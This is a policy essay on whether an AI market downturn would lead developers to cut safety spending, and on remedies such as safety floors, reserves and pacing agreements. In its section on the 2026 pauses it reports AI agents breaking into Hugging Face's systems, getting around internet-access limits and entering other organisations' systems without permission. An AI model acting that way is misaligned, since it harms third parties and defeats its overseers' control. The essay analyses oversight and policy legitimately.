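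Employees also lost influence. According to Tech Policy Press, Zuckerberg told Donald Trump in 2020 that he had "a staff problem", because Facebook employees wanted the company to act on one of Trump's posts. Many of those employees lost their jobs two years later. Workers who could easily find another job could object more freely than those who feared the next layoffs. A downturn could reduce the influence of safety researchers at AI developers in the same way, even at a lab whose own budget had not fallen.

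Social media companies, like AI developers, have a few large rivals, similar investors and safety spending that outsiders can't see. Some of them also develop AI. But a platform's moderators mainly protect its own users, and a failure at Twitter did not put Meta out of business. Twitter's cut could therefore make its rivals look better without making them less safe. AI developers that share safety research or face a common risk of catastrophe would also have to consider the protection they lose when a rival cuts safety spending.

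## What AI developers have done, 2023 to 2026

Twitter gave a regulator figures for its safety staff before and after its cuts, but AI developers publish very few such figures. Most of the evidence on how they treat safety therefore comes from promises, reorganisations, written policies and pauses, and much of it predates the downturn that began in October 2026.

### What is known about safety spending

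In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by that date, spread over four years. The team, called Superalignment, was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had been struggling for compute. Fortune soon reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never came close to providing 20 percent. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much compute the team received.

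Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, safety's share of its compute could have been far below 20 percent. Suppose it had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, used 100 in the following year and doubled its use every year after that. It would have used 1,500 units in four years, and the 20 promised for safety would have been 1.3 percent of that total.

Staff counts are just as patchy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term safety of advanced AI and that about 16 were left. This was one person's estimate, and it excluded people working on the safety of current products.

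Anthropic did not disclose what it spends on safety research in a draft of its share prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which draws on Reuters' review of the draft. The company acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns are unclear. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) covers the public version of 26 October and gives many figures for compute, but none for safety. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) mentions a $200 million commitment, but it is for studying how AI affects the economy and society.

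The best available figure comes from Anthropic's September blog post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work took about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development. A second figure, 12 percent, is harder to interpret because two articles describe it differently. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it as safety's share of the compute for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, which would mean it doesn't measure safety work.

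Six percent of the estimated $5.9 billion that went into training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 is about $350 million, or 4 percent of the whole compute bill. This figure, based on the accounts for that period, is very rough. It assumes that one week in July was typical of the preceding six months, and it leaves out salaries. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and notes that some safety research needs people more than chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. Whether that is true depends largely on staff time, for which there is no figure.

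Some of the cost of safety is lost sales, which don't appear as spending. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, the latter according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Those customers therefore brought in roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion. Not all of their violations concern safety, but the sum is several times the rough estimate for safety compute. A lab short of money could leave its safety budget uncut and still become less safe by taking longer to block such customers.

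Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to publish any figure for safety's share of their money, staff or compute.

### The downturn since October 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares, reached a record on 6 October 2026. CNA (2026) reported that by 25 November the narrower Nasdaq-100 had briefly fallen 20 percent below its own 6 October record close, and an index of chip makers was 43 percent below its June peak. *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026) dates the start of the sell-off to August.

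Borrowing became more expensive too. The yield on some bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI compute, reached almost 18 percent. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that the extra interest lenders demand for default risk rose over three months by 5.6 percentage points for CoreWeave and 1.8 for Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI. The price of insuring Alphabet's debt against default also reached a record, although Alphabet is much richer than either company.

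OpenAI had been seeking $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At the end of October it lowered its target to $20 billion and its valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to a Financial Times report cited by Ma (2026) in *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street*. OpenAI may use up $45 billion of cash this year. At that rate, $20 billion would last about five months, and $30 billion would last about eight.

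Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at $83 each. They fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, 11 percent below the offer price, but closed at $106.45 five days later. Accounts of how much the listing raised range from $81 billion, in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, to more than $100 billion, in CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává*. Before the listing, Anthropic already had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

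| Developer | Signs of strain | Money still available |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Smaller funding round; revenue almost a fifth below plan in November | $20 billion sought from investors |
| Anthropic | Shares below the offer price for a few days | At least $81 billion from the listing, besides its earlier cash |
| Meta | S&P, a credit rating agency, cut its outlook to negative and expects a cash shortfall of $71 billion in 2027 | Plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares |
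| Google | Shares of its parent, Alphabet, 35% below their midyear level | Continued with its spending plans |
| xAI | Record cost of insuring the debt of its parent, SpaceX | $40 billion of new loans to SpaceX |

OpenAI is the closest to lab A, but its income has not fallen. Its revenue was running at about $40 billion a year in August and $50 billion at the end of November, but it had planned for more and has committed to buying about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade.

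A shortfall against a plan can hurt a lab as much as a fall in income. Suppose a lab expects a budget of 50 and signs compute contracts for 30. If the budget turns out to be 40, the lab is only a fifth short, but the money left after the contracts halves from 20 to 10, and that money has to cover safety staff. Anthropic faces the same danger if customers leave, since it must pay for about 80 percent of its commitments however much compute it uses, but it has far more cash to fall back on.

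### Whether anyone has cut safety since October

It is unclear whether any developer has cut safety spending in the downturn. CNA's and CzechCrunch's articles on the downturn don't mention such cuts, but they are about share prices, debt and revenue, so this is weak evidence that there were no cuts. A lab that quietly left safety jobs unfilled, or gave its safety researchers fewer chips, would not show up in such coverage. The downturn is also only two months old, and labs plan their budgets further ahead than that.

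The only documented change since 6 October is an increase, with Anthropic moving staff to safety and security work. The latest group of more than 100 people is about 2 percent of the company's workforce, which was about 5,300 in September. Anthropic is not short of money, so the move is weak evidence of how a lab under financial pressure would behave.

Who controls a developer may also matter. Anthropic's seven founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on important matters, and the company acknowledges in its prospectus that they may make decisions that lower the value of its shares. They could therefore protect safety spending even if other shareholders wanted to cut it. The arrangement gives less protection against lenders, and none if the founders decide that speed matters more. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects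 to lose to its rivals if it fails.

### Disputed cases before the downturn

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assesses whether models pose catastrophic risks. In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), OpenAI said that the team still exists and that research leaders for cyber risk, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, and the dispute is mostly about what counts as disbanding a team.

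Both accounts describe a reorganisation but give no evidence of a cut, and it is unknown whether spending changed. Constantin writes that OpenAI called the change streamlining before a share listing, so investors may have influenced it. But the company was not short of money, since it had recently bought back nearly $7 billion of its own shares.

OpenAI's earlier merger of safety and research was also a reorganisation, and Stan notes that it was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed its safety staff under a head of research. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left during the merger. A team that loses several experienced people may achieve less even with the same budget, but the size of that effect cannot be measured from a list of departures.

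Superalignment is the OpenAI case closest to a cut in safety spending. If Fortune's sources were right, the company gave the team much less compute than it had promised, but its total safety spending may still have grown. OpenAI's revenue was rising quickly in 2024, so the case suggests that a developer can favor other work over safety when it allocates compute, even in a boom.

Former xAI employees complain that the company never had much safety work to cut. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes one who said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company." The same person claimed that Elon Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and deliberately pushed for a less restricted model. Musk attributed some of the departures from xAI to a restructuring intended to speed up work. The former employees are anonymous and may have left on bad terms, but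 xAI's model, Grok, had generated sexualised images of children, which is consistent with weak safeguards.

There is no figure for xAI's safety spending at any date, so it is unknown whether the company cut it. If the former employees are right, Musk chose the low level of spending, and a shortage of money played no part.

### Written links to rivals' conduct

Two developers have stated in their own policies that what they do about safety may depend on their rivals.

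OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards the company requires before it releases a dangerous model. In April 2025 OpenAI added that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has released such a system, and it must announce the change publicly. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

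In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it weakened the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped alone, the developers "with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to TIME, it also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

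The two policies respond to different things, as these hypothetical cases show.

| What a rival does | Under OpenAI's clause | Under Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts safety research but keeps its safeguards | Nothing changes | The promise to match rivals becomes easier to keep |
| Releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards | OpenAI may weaken its own, within limits | The promise to match rivals becomes easier to keep |
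| Moves money from safety to speed and catches up | Nothing changes until it releases such a model | Anthropic may no longer have to pause |
| Runs short of money and falls behind | Nothing changes | Anthropic's lead grows, so the duty to pause is more likely to apply |

Suppose the numbers in the three-lab example measure the strength of safeguards, and A drops from 10 to 4. A clause like OpenAI's would allow B and C to drop to 5 each, as long as they met the other conditions. The total would then be 14 instead of 30.

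The condition on overall risk should prevent this in many cases. B can plausibly claim that relaxing its filters adds hardly any risk of deliberate misuse, because the weakest safeguards matter most there. It can't claim this about accidents caused by its own system, so OpenAI's clause should not permit B to weaken its safeguards against those. Much depends on who judges the added risk, and the clause leaves that to OpenAI.

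The condition in Anthropic's policy depends mainly on speed, so the policy is more likely to require a pause when a rival loses funding and slows down, and less likely to require one when the rival maintains its speed by cutting safety. Neither policy requires a developer to cut anything or sets a safety budget. A lab could fully comply with both while reducing research whose results would only matter years later.

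### The pauses of August and September

Developers also held back several times in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks. Ghaffary also mentions the pause in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

In September OpenAI went further and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to a training run on 20 September in which an agent got around the limits on its internet access. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI then halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO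 announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and its riskier training exercises after four of its models entered other organisations' systems without permission. It blamed a misconfigured test environment and found no evidence that the models had deliberately evaded oversight.

Safety is the most convincing explanation for these pauses. Each followed a specific failure and affected the activity that had gone wrong. The downturn can't explain them, because they began before 6 October, when OpenAI was still hoping to raise $30 billion. There is also no sign that one company paused because the other had. The companies may also have wanted to avoid lawsuits and new regulation, but those risks arise from safety failures too.

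OpenAI kept competing despite the pauses, and by the end of November it had released a later model, GPT-6.2. CzechCrunch attributes OpenAI's disappointing revenue mainly to that model's lukewarm reception.

### A promise that a rival matched

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised within days that his company would do the same. This is the clearest case in the record of one developer raising its safety commitments to match a rival's.

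In the "Race to the Top" that Amodei describes, some of the pressure comes from recruits. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, this gives rivals one reason to match a step that costs little.

According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, neither company has given evaluators everything it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. This promise has been hard to keep even though evaluators cost a lab far less than slower development would. A rival can match a promise immediately and still fail to keep it fully.

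Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### Anthropic's delay to January

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would continue if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Scripps News also reports that Anthropic held back the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research.

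The announcement came during the downturn, so saving money may have been a motive. Világgazdaság argues that slower development could make Anthropic more efficient, since most of its compute doesn't serve paying customers. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, although other news may have moved the price.

A shortage of money is still an unlikely explanation for the delays. Anthropic had just raised at least $81 billion, and delaying a training run does not cancel the company's compute contracts. It expected to pay SpaceXAI, one of its suppliers, about $3.1 billion a month from December. The delay would bring in money only if customers used the freed chips. Amodei described the delays as costly.

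Anthropic had already disclosed in the prospectus it filed on 26 October that it had delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to protect its technology from theft. Neither The Indian Express nor WPXI makes clear whether this was the same delay. If it was, the company made the decision before its shares were listed and before the worst of the sell-off in November.

The work done during the delay benefits the public, but protection against theft also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. Moving staff to alignment and monitoring benefits others more than protection against theft does.

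Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic probably risked less by waiting than it would have against a stronger competitor, because OpenAI had withheld one model and disappointed customers with the next. The delay is consistent with Anthropic's February policy if the company believed it had a significant lead. Anthropic may also have wanted to show lawmakers and recruits that slowing down is possible. If OpenAI catches up before January, Anthropic's response would help distinguish between these explanations.

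## Minimum safety budgets

The written policies of OpenAI and Anthropic allow either company to cut its safety budget. A safety floor, a minimum that every developer must meet, would limit such cuts. The floor's effectiveness in a downturn depends on what it measures, since some minimums shrink along with a lab's budget.

### Four kinds of floor

A floor can require a fixed sum, a share of the budget, a share of compute, or a result such as passing a set of safety tests. In the example, lab A meets all four before the downturn by spending 10 on safety. For the compute floor, suppose that A spends 24 of its budget of 40 on compute under long contracts and that safety work uses a quarter of that compute. The table shows how far A could cut safety spending once its budget falls to 32.

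| Floor | Least A must spend on safety | Most it can spend on speed | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed sum of 10 | 10 | 22 | 31% |
| 25% of the budget | 8 | 24 | 25% |
| 25% of compute | 6 | 26 | 19% |
| Passing tests that cost A 10 | 10 | 22 | 31% |

The fixed sum protects A's safety spending in the downturn, but if A's budget doubled to 80 in a boom, the same 10 would be only 12.5 percent of it. A minimum set as a share of the budget grows with the budget but allows a proportional cut in the downturn.

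The compute floor gives the least protection here because it doesn't cover staff. A could dismiss all its safety researchers, who cost 4, and still comply by reserving the required chips, even if nobody had time to use them.

If a rule requires a safety result instead of a minimum budget, the amount A must spend depends on its model. If the downturn leaves A with a weaker model that needs only 7 in safety spending to pass the tests, A may spend 7. If the model is as capable as planned, A must find the full 10 or delay the release. But tests cover only dangers that someone knows how to measure, so A could still drop research that might take years to become useful.

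A floor also changes what rivals do. In the earlier example of labs that follow each other's cuts, A's drop to 4 led B and C to cut to 8 each, for a total of 20. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its budget on safety, A would spend 8 and the others 10 each, for a total of 28.

A floor raises total safety spending by much less if rivals already make up part of the shortfall. In the public-goods model, A spends 4 after its loss, and B and C spend 12 each. A 25 percent floor raises A's spending to 8, but B and C then cut theirs to about 10.7 each. The total rises only from 28 to 29.3, and A is worse off than it would be without the floor.

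### Who has proposed a floor

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, contains the best-known proposal. It called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. This appeal had no means of enforcement.

They described a third as comparable to spending on AI capabilities. That would be true only if about another third went to something else, since a lab that spent the rest on capabilities would spend twice as much on them as on safety. Their list of safety work is also broad, and includes reducing bias and defending society against misuse of AI as well as tests for dangerous capabilities and research into how models work.

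A one-third floor would require A to spend 13.3 on safety before the downturn and 10.7 after it. Anthropic's 6 percent estimate for safety is a share of research compute, not of money, but it is far enough below a third to suggest that the floor would be a big change for a leading lab.

According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the AI Futures Project has since proposed a minimum share of compute for safety research that outsiders can inspect and another for serving customers. The plan also limits which models a lab may use for research and caps monthly risk.

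IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes that the government identify the kinds of automated AI research that could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed one, incentives would encourage it to move resources from that research to safety work or to serving customers. Because the shift would depend on the danger of the research, a lab couldn't escape it merely by being short of money.

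ARI (2026), an American policy group, wants minimum federal standards for the safety frameworks that developers publish, with independent checks on compliance. The standards would set a minimum quality for a lab's precautions, which a lab could meet as cheaply as it was able to.

### What the law requires

None of the main AI laws appears to require a particular level of safety spending. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice also agree to give the people who manage these risks appropriate staff, money and compute, but the code doesn't specify how much is appropriate.

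California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI says New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share requirements with the California law, and asks Congress to build a national framework on those shared requirements.

Tests, reports and audits cost money, so these laws do set an indirect minimum for safety spending. Suppose lab A needs 3 to carry out everything its framework promises. It could cut safety spending from 10 to 4 without breaking the law, and most of the cut would come from research. In California it could also weaken the framework, if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

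### How a weak floor can lower safety

A safety minimum can make a product less safe if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a game between a generalist, which builds a general AI model, and a specialist, which adapts that model for a particular use such as medical screening.

The generalist moves first and gives the model some level of safety, and the specialist can then add more. Each pays the square of what it adds, so doubling a contribution quadruples its cost. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and the companies agree in advance how to divide that revenue. Suppose they split it equally.

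1. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, the point at which a little more safety would cost as much as it earned. The product's safety is 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 and pays 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.
2. A regulator now requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, slightly less than it already has.
3. The generalist stops spending on safety. The specialist has to add all 0.49 itself, which costs 0.240. Since its revenue is 0.245, it still makes a tiny profit and stays in business.
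4. The generalist also receives 0.245 but pays nothing, so it earns more than before. Safety has fallen from 0.5 to 0.49.

The loss is small in this case but can be larger. By the same formulas, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the level of the floor, so a floor of 0.38 would reduce it by almost a quarter. With a floor below 0.375, the generalist would lose more in revenue than it saved by cutting back, so it carries on as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak floor on the specialist lowers safety.

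Minimum safety budgets for both companies can solve the problem. If the generalist must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must raise it to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies couldn't rely on a promise to do this, because the specialist would gain by adding less safety once the generalist had paid for its part.

Labs A, B and C are generalists, so a government that regulated only the hospitals and banks using their models might let a lab that is short of money save by leaving more of the safety work to those customers. The result concerns safety that raises a product's revenue, so it is weak evidence about work to prevent catastrophes.

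### Why the same floor is harmless in another model

In Tsoy's model of an AI provider and the competing firms that use its model, a minimum never reduces safety investment, unlike in Laufer and colleagues' model. The main reason seems to be that Tsoy's provider negotiates its fees after it has invested. If it leaves more safety work to the firms, they have to spend more themselves and will pay the provider less. Laufer and colleagues' generalist agrees on its share of revenue before it invests, so it can pass on the work without losing any of that share.

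A minimum safety budget may fail to raise safety, even if it never lowers it. Suppose each firm wants a model trained on 100 units of safety data. The provider's training is equivalent to 40 units, so the firm adds the other 60.

| Rule | Provider's part | Each firm's part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| The finished product needs 80 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| The finished product needs 130 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
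| The provider's model needs 70 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| The provider's model needs 120 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

The third row assumes that the provider doesn't respond to the stricter rule, though in some cases it would also invest more. In the fourth row, the rule makes nobody safer, but it may save money because the provider does the work once instead of each firm doing it separately.

Strict minimums reduce profits in this model. If a firm saves 50 by using the AI but must spend 60 on additional safety training, it will stop using the AI. The provider may leave the market if the minimum for its own model is too expensive. A downturn makes both more likely, since a smaller market leaves less profit to pay for the same safety work. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement by regulators, which would probably be hardest to achieve for the catastrophic risks that his model leaves out.

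### When labs use the extra safety to go faster

A minimum safety budget still lets labs race with the rest of their compute. Gan tests this by imposing higher safety shares on all three labs in his racing model. The next table gives his results, except for the fourth column, which is derived from his formulas and shows what the risk would have been if the labs had not changed their pace.

| Safety share of compute | Share for capability research | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if research had stayed at 50% | Probability under a common rule on pace |
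|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 65% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 46% | 4% |

The labs use some of the gain to go faster, as they do when safety work becomes more productive, because each month of delay now prevents less harm. With a 25 percent safety share, the extra speed cancels about a quarter of the benefit. The floor still lowers the probability of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, but a common rule on how fast labs may go would lower it far more.

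Putting 25 percent of compute into safety and 75 percent into capability research leaves the labs none for serving customers. A real lab needs its customers' money, so more of its safety compute would probably have to come from capability research. The AI Futures Project's separate minimum for customers would also help, because if safety had to get 25 percent and customers 45, labs could put at most 30 percent into capability research.

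Gan's model can't show which floor works best when budgets fall. In the model, safety progress depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, so a 25 percent floor protects people equally well at small and large labs. A real lab would presumably get less safety research from the same share of a smaller budget.

### Practical objections

One objection is that a lab could meet the floor by relabelling other work as safety. Suppose A cuts its safety spending to 4 but also spends 5 on training its model to follow instructions, which makes the model both safer and easier to sell. If A counts all of this as safety, it reports 9 and meets a floor of 8. Even an honest accountant might struggle to classify this spending, because some of the work serves both purposes. Anthropic's 6 percent estimate, for example, relied on best-effort labels.

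A lab could also reduce its required safety spending by understating its total budget. If A left its early experiments out of its accounts and reported a budget of 24 instead of 32, a 25 percent floor would require only 6 instead of 8. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) therefore recommends counting all the money and compute a project uses on the way to the final system.

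Regulators could publish a list of what counts as safety work and send auditors to check. Regulators could also count work that serves both purposes at half its cost, so that A's 5 would add only 2.5 and its total of 6.5 would miss the floor. Requiring labs to publish the research would let outside experts judge it, but would also give rivals the findings. Labs can't publish their security details, so auditors would have to inspect those privately.

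Another objection is that money doesn't guarantee results. In Gan's model, five times as much safety compute makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. A lab forced to spend a fixed amount may also choose projects that are easy to expand over more useful ones. Requiring a safety result instead of a spending level avoids this, but someone has to check that the lab achieved it.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines a system in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to check compliance. The system can fail if the government pays these regulators only for catching unsafe companies. Suppose careful checking costs a regulator 1 and each catch earns it 3. If companies behave safely because they know the regulator is careful, it catches nobody and loses 1, while a careless regulator loses nothing.

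Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators every time, except when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. With the same numbers, a careful regulator earns 2, while a careless one earns nothing if companies take advantage of it and the government finds out. The government therefore needs inspectors good enough to check the regulators. Strong incentives can also slow companies down unnecessarily when the danger is low.

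Even good inspectors can't rule out every rare catastrophe a model might cause. Bengio and colleagues point out that tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but can't reliably show that it lacks one. Requiring developers to achieve specific results therefore suits ordinary faults and safeguards against known kinds of misuse, while a spending floor makes more sense for research into dangers that nobody can yet measure.

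The burden on small firms depends on whether the minimum is a fixed sum or a share of the budget. For a lab with a budget of 12, a fixed minimum of 10 would take most of the money, whereas a 25 percent minimum would take 3. Regulators could also exempt small developers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that rules for advanced AI might apply to companies whose yearly spending on AI research or compute exceeds a threshold.

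A threshold of this kind could exempt a lab in a downturn even though its existing models were as dangerous as before. If the rules applied to labs with budgets above 35, for example, A would be exempt when its budget fell to 32. Applying the threshold to a three-year average would help. With budgets of 40, 40 and 32, A's average is 37.3, so it would still have to comply.

A minimum safety budget is harder to apply to developers abroad. If A, B and C must each spend 10 on safety and a foreign lab with a budget of 40 spends only 4, the foreign lab has 36 left for speed, compared with 30 for B and C and 22 for A. A country can apply its minimum to every developer that sells there, much as the EU AI Act covers foreign companies that sell models in the EU. This gives little protection against a lab with enough customers elsewhere, whose model could still cause a catastrophe that affects everyone.

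Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the AI Futures Project's Plan A as essentially an arms control deal. The United States and China would regulate advanced AI jointly, so that neither had to worry about the other cutting corners to get ahead. An agreement like this would answer the objection, but each country would need a way to check what the other's labs were doing.

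### A reserve for bad years

Bank regulators face a similar problem with rules that become hardest to meet in a recession. A bank's capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the international Basel III rules, regulators can require banks to build up extra capital when lending grows too fast and let them use it when times are bad. The Bank of England, for example, cut this extra requirement from 1 percent to zero in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

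Suppose a bank with loans of 1,000 must hold capital of 80, plus another 25 that it builds up in good years. It then loses 20, which leaves it with 85. If the regulator still required capital of 10.5 percent of loans, 85 would support loans of only about 810, and the bank would have to lend much less just when businesses needed credit. If the regulator drops the extra requirement, 85 is enough and lending can continue.

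A safety reserve could copy the first half of this, the saving in good years. In each of three good years, lab A could spend 10 on safety and 28 on speed, and pay 2 into a reserve. If its budget then fell to 32, a 25 percent floor would require 8 for safety. Adding 2 a year from the reserve would keep safety spending at 10 for three years and leave 24 a year for speed. A fixed sum of 10 would leave only 22 for speed.

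If only A had to save, it would fall 2 behind its rivals in the good years, so the rule would have to cover every lab. The money would also have to be out of A's reach, because a lab close to bankruptcy might spend it on speed, or its lenders might claim it. An independent trustee could hold it in cash or government bonds rather than AI shares, which would probably lose value just when the labs needed the reserve.

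Relaxing the requirement in bad years is harder to justify for safety spending than for banks. Bank regulators do it so that lending can continue, but a lower safety floor would let labs cut the work the floor is meant to protect. Drawing on a reserve avoids this problem because the work continues with money from another source.

Relaxing the floor could make sense if the downturn also made AI less dangerous. Bengio and colleagues want requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain levels of capability and relax if progress slows. Under such a rule, A's floor would not fall because A was short of money, but it might fall if labs stopped developing stronger models for a long time. Regulators would still have to keep the part of the floor that pays for safeguards and monitoring, since people would keep using the models labs had already released.

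## Joint commitments and pooled safety funds

Labs can promise one another to slow down or spend more on safety without a law requiring it. But nobody can then fine a lab that breaks its promise, so the promise holds only while each lab expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh work out when this condition is met for two firms developing a dangerous technology. Their model also helps to show what a downturn could do to an agreement that worked in a boom.

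### How two rivals can pace each other

Each firm in the model chooses at every moment how fast to develop its technology, from a complete pause to full speed. The safety threshold is the highest level of capability that people can handle safely. It rises steadily, but more slowly than the capability of a firm at full speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. When either firm exceeds it, both risk a disaster, and the risk may grow the further that firm goes above it. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's improves.

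Pacing means racing up to the threshold and then developing only as fast as the threshold rises. For illustration, suppose the threshold rises half as fast as a firm can develop at full speed. A year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 40 percent and lowers its rival's by 30 percent, so profits grow by about 10 percent a year if both race and 5 percent if both pace. Both firms discount future profits by 15 percent a year. The table gives each path's value in years of current profit, assuming the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

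| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10.0 | 12.5 | Racing |
| 10% | 10.0 | 6.7 | Either |
| 25% | 10.0 | 3.3 | Pacing |

When the hazard is below 5 percent a year, a firm expects to lose less from it than it gains from faster growth, so it would abandon any agreement to limit its pace. Above 20 percent, a firm in the lead would slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing. Dropping to half speed costs it 20 percent a year in profits, but the hazard it avoids outweighs that loss until the rival catches up.

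Between 5 and 20 percent, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it by slowing down alone. Each can threaten to race forever if the other speeds up. This threat is enough to keep both firms at the threshold, and it is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

But the most profitable agreement is not always the safest. With a hazard of 10 percent, both firms in this example could earn more by taking turns going above the threshold than by staying at it.

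### What dearer capital does to an agreement

AI companies and their suppliers had already issued more than $500 billion of debt in 2026, according to Világgazdaság, so higher interest rates affect much of the industry. When investors demand higher returns, they value distant profits less. If the hazard is constant, this doesn't change the limits of 5 and 20 percent, but it makes an agreement harder to start and easier to cheat on.

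If models are already above the threshold, the firms have to pause until safety catches up, and a long pause may not be worth it to them. They also have to notice when a rival cheats. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide a new model for some time before they release it, which lets a cheat build a lead before its rival responds. Their formulas give these limits for the example:

| Hazard per year | Discount rate per year | Longest pause the firms would accept | Longest hiding time at which pacing survives |
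|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 39 months | 40 months |
| 10% | 25% | 22 months | 22 months |
| 6% | 15% | 11 months | 8 months |
| 6% | 25% | 6 months | 4 months |

Raising the discount rate from 15 to 25 percent cuts every limit by almost half.

More expensive capital does more damage if the hazard grows as the firms get further ahead of safety, because much of the danger that pacing avoids is then years away, and a firm with expensive capital gives distant dangers little weight. A downturn could also slow safety research, which would make the threshold rise more slowly. The next table assumes that the yearly hazard grows by 2 percentage points for each year of full-speed development above the threshold.

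| Discount rate per year | Speed of the threshold, compared with full speed | Both pace | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 50% | 10.00 | 8.76 |
| 20% | 50% | 6.67 | 6.56 |
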